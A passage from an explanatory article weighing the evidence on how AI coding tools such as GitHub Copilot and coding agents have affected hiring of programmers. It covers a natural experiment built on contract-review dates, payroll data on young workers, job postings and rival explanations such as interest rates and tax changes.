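They also show that a simpler comparison can mislead badly, making AI appear to destroy or create jobs depending on the measure. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, technical hiring at companies that adopted GitHub Copilot fell by 10.1% relative to companies that never did, but the adopters' technical headcount rose by 6.7%. The adopters had hired unusually many people in 2021, so their later hiring looked low and their later headcount looked high.

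### Contract reviews as a natural experiment

GitHub sells large companies a system for storing code and controlling who may change it. In January 2023 it launched a version of Copilot, a separate product, for large companies. Programmers at these companies can't install such a tool until lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers approve it. Those people already meet GitHub's sales staff at contract reviews, on dates the companies set before Copilot went on sale.

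Suppose two similar companies have their reviews in March and November 2023. The March company gets an easy chance to buy Copilot eight months earlier, for a reason unrelated to its hiring plans. Both face the same interest rates, tax law and industry slump, so any difference in their hiring until November is a clue to Copilot's effect.

The method fails if the companies with early reviews differ in some other way that affects hiring. They were larger, because GitHub's sales staff had signed up the biggest customers early in the year, but adjusting for size and industry hardly changed the results. Raymond and Dillon also found that reviews held before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring over the next two quarters. If the 2023 reviews had coincided with general cost cutting, companies would probably have hired fewer accountants afterward, but they didn't.

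The table compares companies a year after their review with companies still waiting for theirs. "Technical" workers are those who build, test, deploy, secure or support software. The ranges are based on the study's standard errors.

| Outcome | Difference after a year | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Technical hires per month | −7.6% | About −14% to just below 0 |
| Technical workers leaving | +2.9% | About −5% to +12% |
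| Technical headcount | −1.6% | About −5% to +2% |

Only the fall in hiring is statistically significant. The companies also advertised 14% fewer technical jobs, and their advertisements stayed open no longer than before. That suggests they wanted fewer people, since trouble finding suitable candidates would have kept the advertisements open longer.

The small change in headcount is what we would expect from the fall in hiring. The average company had 823 technical workers and hired 17.7 a month, so a 7.6% fall in hiring means about 16 fewer hires over a year, or 2% of the technical staff. A change of that size would have been hard to detect, so the study's finding of "no change" doesn't mean that headcount stayed the same.

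### From 7.6% to 29%

The 7.6% figure covers every company that had reached its review, including those that didn't buy Copilot. Some companies still waiting for review had already bought it. After a year, the reviewed companies were only 19.3 percentage points more likely to have Copilot.

If a review affects hiring only by leading companies to adopt Copilot, the whole difference must come from the 19 or so companies in every 100 that adopted because of the review. Hiring at those companies must have fallen by much more than 7.6% to pull down the average for all 100. To estimate by how much, Raymond and Dillon divide the effect on hiring by the effect on adoption. They measure hiring in logarithms, in which a fall of 7.6% is −0.079:

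−0.079 ÷ 0.193 ≈ −0.41, and *e*^(−0.41) ≈ 0.66

The monthly data therefore imply that adopting Copilot cut technical hiring by about 34% at these companies. The same division with quarterly data gives −0.340 in logarithms, a 29% cut, which is the study's main estimate. At that rate, a company that would otherwise have hired 55 technical workers in a quarter would have hired 39.

The 29% estimate is much less certain than the 7.6% one. Its 95% range runs from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%, so it includes zero. We can be fairly confident that the reviews reduced hiring, but much less sure by how much Copilot reduced it at each company that adopted it. We also learn little from the estimate about the most enthusiastic companies, which would have bought Copilot without waiting for a review.

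### Junior engineers and experienced engineers

To find out which jobs were affected, Raymond and Dillon used a language model to estimate how much of each technical job consisted of writing, testing, explaining and debugging code. They based the estimates on descriptions of jobs that people had started before Copilot's launch. The average share ranged from 47% for software engineers to 5% for design engineers, who mostly work on hardware and other physical products.

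Hiring fell for jobs that were both junior and code-heavy. The estimated effect on junior hiring was negative in the four most code-heavy roles and positive in the other four. At the companies that adopted because of their review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%. Adoption cut the code-heavy roles' share of these companies' junior technical hires from 72% to an estimated 52%.

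A likely reason is that junior engineers often get coding tasks that somebody else has already specified, which are easy to give to a tool. Experienced engineers' coding is harder to separate from their design decisions and their responsibility for other people's work. But the study can't show whether Copilot was already saving time or managers cut hiring because they expected it to.

The central estimate is that hiring of experienced software engineers fell by about 15%, but this is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The total also includes people who changed positions within the same company. Reviewed companies hired about 13% fewer experienced software engineers from outside, while internal moves showed no clear change. New hires into experienced positions were also, on average, 1.3 years further from their first degree. An engineer with a few years' experience may therefore have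 found it harder to change employers than the overall result suggests.

The data end in June 2025, when few large companies used coding agents, so the study measures the effect of a tool that mostly completed lines of code and answered questions. Agents could reduce hiring further or affect more senior jobs. But companies that cut hiring because they expected too much of Copilot may have since increased it again.

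The estimates also describe individual companies rather than the whole market. A graduate whom a bank turns down may find work at a startup. The bank then hires one fewer person, but total employment doesn't change. The average company in the sample was 47 years old and had more than 8,000 employees, and younger companies may have responded to cheaper coding by hiring more.

Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. It isn't obvious which result Microsoft would prefer, since lower hiring costs might appeal to executives while fewer jobs for beginners might bring bad publicity. The study's reliance on GitHub's private customer records is a more practical concern, because other researchers can't easily check them.

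### Young workers in payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that run a year longer, to June 2026, and so cover the spread of agents. The records include between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up. Software developers and customer service representatives are both in the most exposed group.

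From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left employment of young workers in the exposed occupations 19% below the level it would have reached if it had grown as fast as in the others. The shortfall had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. As in the Copilot study, the gap for young workers came from reduced hiring rather than more departures.

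The 19% figure covers many occupations, not just programming. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates these results every month, tracks software developers separately. In July 2026 it showed large declines since late 2022 for developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next-youngest groups and growth for older ones.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say plainly that they haven't shown AI to be the cause, and they give several reasons for caution:

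- In one version of the comparison, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations grew 18 percentage points less than in the least exposed. The difference shrinks to 9 points when they allow for the share of college graduates in each occupation. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.
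- Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic and had begun to lose ground before ChatGPT.
- From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in a national Census Bureau survey.

The mismatch with the Census survey matters less for programmers than for other workers. In professional, information and financial services, where many programmers work, the two sources give nearly the same gap, 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differ mostly in education, health care and public administration.

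In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the same economists add that their estimates that account for overall changes in each company's hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices. The basic age pattern is therefore better established than its exact size or cause.

### Why graduate unemployment hasn't jumped

If young people are losing access to these jobs, we might expect more of them to be out of work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a rise in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates enter the job market. They used the government's monthly household survey and counted people aged 22 to 25 who had left school with a bachelor's as their highest degree.

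Unemployment in this group didn't spike compared with the previous four summers, and it didn't rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. When Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one, the unemployment rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

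These results and the payroll results can both be true because the studies measure different things. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 graduates would normally become programmers and that AI eliminates 40% of those openings. If 15 of the 20 graduates who miss out find other work, they count as employed, even if they earn less and would rather be programming. The other five raise the unemployment rate by only half a percentage point, which would be hard to detect in a survey with few graduates of that age.

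Hiring had already slumped in several of the earlier summers that Fairlie and Wu used for comparison, so they could detect only a further deterioration. Their measure also leaves out graduates who went back to school because the job market was bad. Their results are good evidence against a sudden crisis for graduates in general, but weak evidence about beginners in programming.

Other researchers have also reached conflicting results. Johnston and Makridis found that employment grew through 2024 in sectors more exposed to AI, while Tucker found that early-career hiring fell in exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release (both cited in Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). Both findings could be right if those industries hired fewer beginners and more experienced people. Some of the trends in Tucker's data may predate ChatGPT.

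### Total employment and pay

In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve Board economists Crane and Soto (2026) examined programmers of all ages. They used the same household survey as Fairlie and Wu and counted people in occupations for which programming is an important skill, about 3.7% of American workers according to The Decoder. Their number has kept growing since ChatGPT's release, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than before, after adjusting for trends in the industries that employ them.

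To make that allowance, they calculated how many coders there would be if each industry had kept the same proportion of them. Suppose an industry with 1,000 workers, 100 of them coders, shrinks to 900. At the same proportion, 90 coders would remain. If only 80 remain, something specific to coders must account for the other 10 lost jobs.

A slowdown of 3 percentage points a year, from 5% growth to 2%, would leave employment 8% lower after three years than it would have been. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* correctly uses Crane and Soto's findings to argue that engineers are not disappearing. The same findings suggest that something has reduced demand for them, although a correction after the pandemic boom could also have hit coders harder than their colleagues.

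ADP Research reported that the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier, which seems to contradict this growth. The household survey is the better guide to the national total because ADP's data cover only its own customers, and that group changes over time. From November 2022 to June 2026, total employment across this changing group fell by 3.7%, while official national payrolls grew by 3.1%.

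Pay shows no clear sign of a fall in demand. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations. After ChatGPT's release, base pay rose somewhat faster for software developers aged 22 to 25 than for older developers, though the difference later narrowed. Advertised pay for software development jobs rose 2.1% in the year to December 2025, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the job site's research group.

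Steady pay is weak evidence that demand for programmers has held up. Average pay can rise because employers stop hiring their lowest-paid workers. If a company has three juniors on $70,000, $90,000 and $110,000 and stops filling the lowest-paid position, the average rises from $90,000 to $100,000 without anybody getting a raise. Base pay also leaves out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a developer's income, and employers are often slow to cut salaries.

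### Job postings since agents arrived

Job postings give a more recent measure of demand. The table shows Indeed's index of American software development postings, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes on its data site, FRED, as *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*. The early 2022 and February 2025 figures come from The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025), and the June 2026 figure comes from Indeed Hiring Lab.

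| Date | Software development postings (February 2020 = 100) |
|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Over 200 |
| February 2025 | About 65 |
| December 5, 2025 | 67 |
| May 1, 2026 | 72 |
| June 2026 | About 73 |

Postings for software development jobs had already fallen by about two thirds from their peak when Anthropic launched Claude Code in late February 2025. Indeed Hiring Lab reported in July 2026 that they had grown by almost 15% since the launch, while postings for all jobs had fallen by 7%. Software postings were still far below their level before the pandemic, and Poleg found in *Software development job postings vs. all jobs* that they remained substantially weaker than postings overall in mid-August.

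The recovery mostly favors experienced programmers. Senior roles made up 71% of the increase in postings between May 2025 and May 2026. Postings below senior level made up the other 29%, but these include mid-level jobs, so they don't show that companies want beginners again. Jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37% of the increase. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 47% of software development postings mentioned AI in April, though an employer can mention AI in a posting without changing the job.

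Indeed Hiring Lab calls the timing of the recovery a coincidence "that cannot be ignored", but acknowledges that it doesn't prove agents caused the recovery. We would expect a recovery like this if cheaper software were creating new projects, but also if some other cause of the slump had eased. Postings also aren't hires, since a company can advertise a job it has little intention of filling.

### India and Europe

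American companies may have moved programming jobs abroad instead of automating them. India is the most likely destination, and 58% of the companies in the Copilot study already employed technical workers there in 2021 and 2022. If companies were replacing junior programmers in the United States with engineers in India, their hiring in India should have risen after they reached their contract reviews.

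Raymond and Dillon found no sign of offshoring to India. Their central estimates are a 6% fall in technical hiring in India and a 3% fall in the companies' home countries. But the estimate for India is too imprecise to rule out offshoring, with a 95% range from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 36%. It also doesn't cover Indian companies that sell programming services to foreign customers.

The evidence from Europe is mixed. Indeed Hiring Lab found that software development's share of all postings was rising in most of the large, developed economies it examined, but not in Germany or France. The share can rise even when software postings fall, if other postings fall faster. Humlum and Vestergaard, whom Crane and Soto also cite, found little effect of AI on workers' pay or employment. Their study used Danish records from the first years after ChatGPT, so it isn't evidence about agents.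 The Copilot study's sample also includes European companies, but its main results don't separate them from American ones.

### Over-hiring, interest rates and taxes

Monthly technical hiring in the Copilot study's sample rose from 2.5% to 3.0% of technical staff during 2021, then began to fall in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't explain the start of the slump. Hiring also fell by a third at companies that never adopted Copilot, from 2.7% in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024, which Copilot can't directly explain.

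Companies hired heavily during the pandemic and ended up overstaffed. CIO Dive reported that Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, partly blamed this for the weak tech job market in late 2025. But over-hiring explains the recent losses of young workers less well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers in the most exposed jobs gained about 13 percentage points on those in the least exposed jobs by mid-2020, then lost about 30. The pandemic gain was gone by late 2022, and further losses left the most exposed workers about 17 points below where they had started relative to the least exposed, so over-hiring can't be the only cause.

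The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, the same month technical hiring began to fall. Suppose a company borrows $1 million to build software that will bring in $1.3 million after five years. At 1% interest, it repays about $1.05 million and makes a profit. At 6%, it would have to repay about $1.34 million and would lose money, so it doesn't hire the programmers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and the 18-point gap barely changed. But their measure is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects effects on goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect on software companies that depended on low rates. The contract reviews are a better test because companies reached them at different times under the same interest rates.

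A change in US tax law also made programmers more expensive in 2022. Companies could no longer deduct the full cost of developing software in the year they paid it. For work done in the United States, they had to spread the deduction over five years. Suppose a startup takes in $1 million and spends all of it on American developers. Under the old rule, it would have had no taxable profit. Under the new one, it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it would owe 21% of the other $900,000, or $189,000.

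Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue against the tax explanation by showing that young workers lost ground even in data that excludes technology companies and computer occupations. This is good evidence that the tax change didn't cause the losses in customer service, but it is much weaker evidence about programmers, because they aren't in that data.

Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025, and interest rates had also fallen from their peak. Both changes could have contributed to the recovery in postings, so the recovery isn't clear evidence that agents create programming jobs.

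Remote work may also have hurt beginners. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, points out that it can slow learning on the job and so make young workers less valuable to employers. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI and employment, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the link in a similar analysis of payroll data.

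Raymond and Dillon estimate how much of the slump Copilot might explain. The average company in their data hired 55.3 technical workers a quarter in 2022 and 39.2 in 2024. They attribute 10% of this drop to Copilot if they count only the average effect of reaching a review, and 19% if they count only companies like those that adopted Copilot because of a review. The share rises to 51% if every adopter reacted as strongly as those companies did. Under each assumption, at least about half of the decline through 2024 had other causes, which could include other uses of AI.

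### Who has lost, and how certain is it?

The losses have fallen mainly on people trying to enter the occupation, while most programmers who already had jobs have kept them. The table shows what has happened to each group and, separately, how likely it is that AI was a cause.

| Group | What has happened | How sure the finding is | Is AI a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners in code-heavy jobs | Large companies hire fewer of them | High for the direction, low for the size | Probably one of several |
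| Beginners in other technical jobs | No clear loss at companies that adopted Copilot | Moderate, through mid-2025 | No sign of harm |
| Experienced engineers who stay with their employer | No detectable rise in departures after adoption, and growing employment among older developers | Fairly high | No sign of harm so far |
| Experienced engineers changing employers | Fewer outside hires after Copilot, but more senior postings since 2025 | Low, because the evidence conflicts | Unclear |
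| Programmers in the United States as a whole | More jobs than in 2022, but slower growth | Fairly high | Plausible but unproven |
| Recent graduates in all fields | No unusual rise in unemployment in summer 2026 | Fairly high for a large rise, low for a small one | No sign of a large effect |
| Programmers in India | No detectable change in hiring by foreign companies | Very low | Unknown |

These are averages, and some experienced engineers have lost jobs in layoffs that their employers blamed on AI. The Copilot study can't rule out that departures rose by as much as 12%, and it counts resignations and dismissals together.

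The evidence is weaker for agents than for Copilot. The payroll records and job postings cover the period when agents spread but don't isolate the agents' effect. Raymond and Dillon point out that software companies usually sell new AI products through existing contracts with scheduled reviews, so researchers could use the same method to measure how agents affect hiring.
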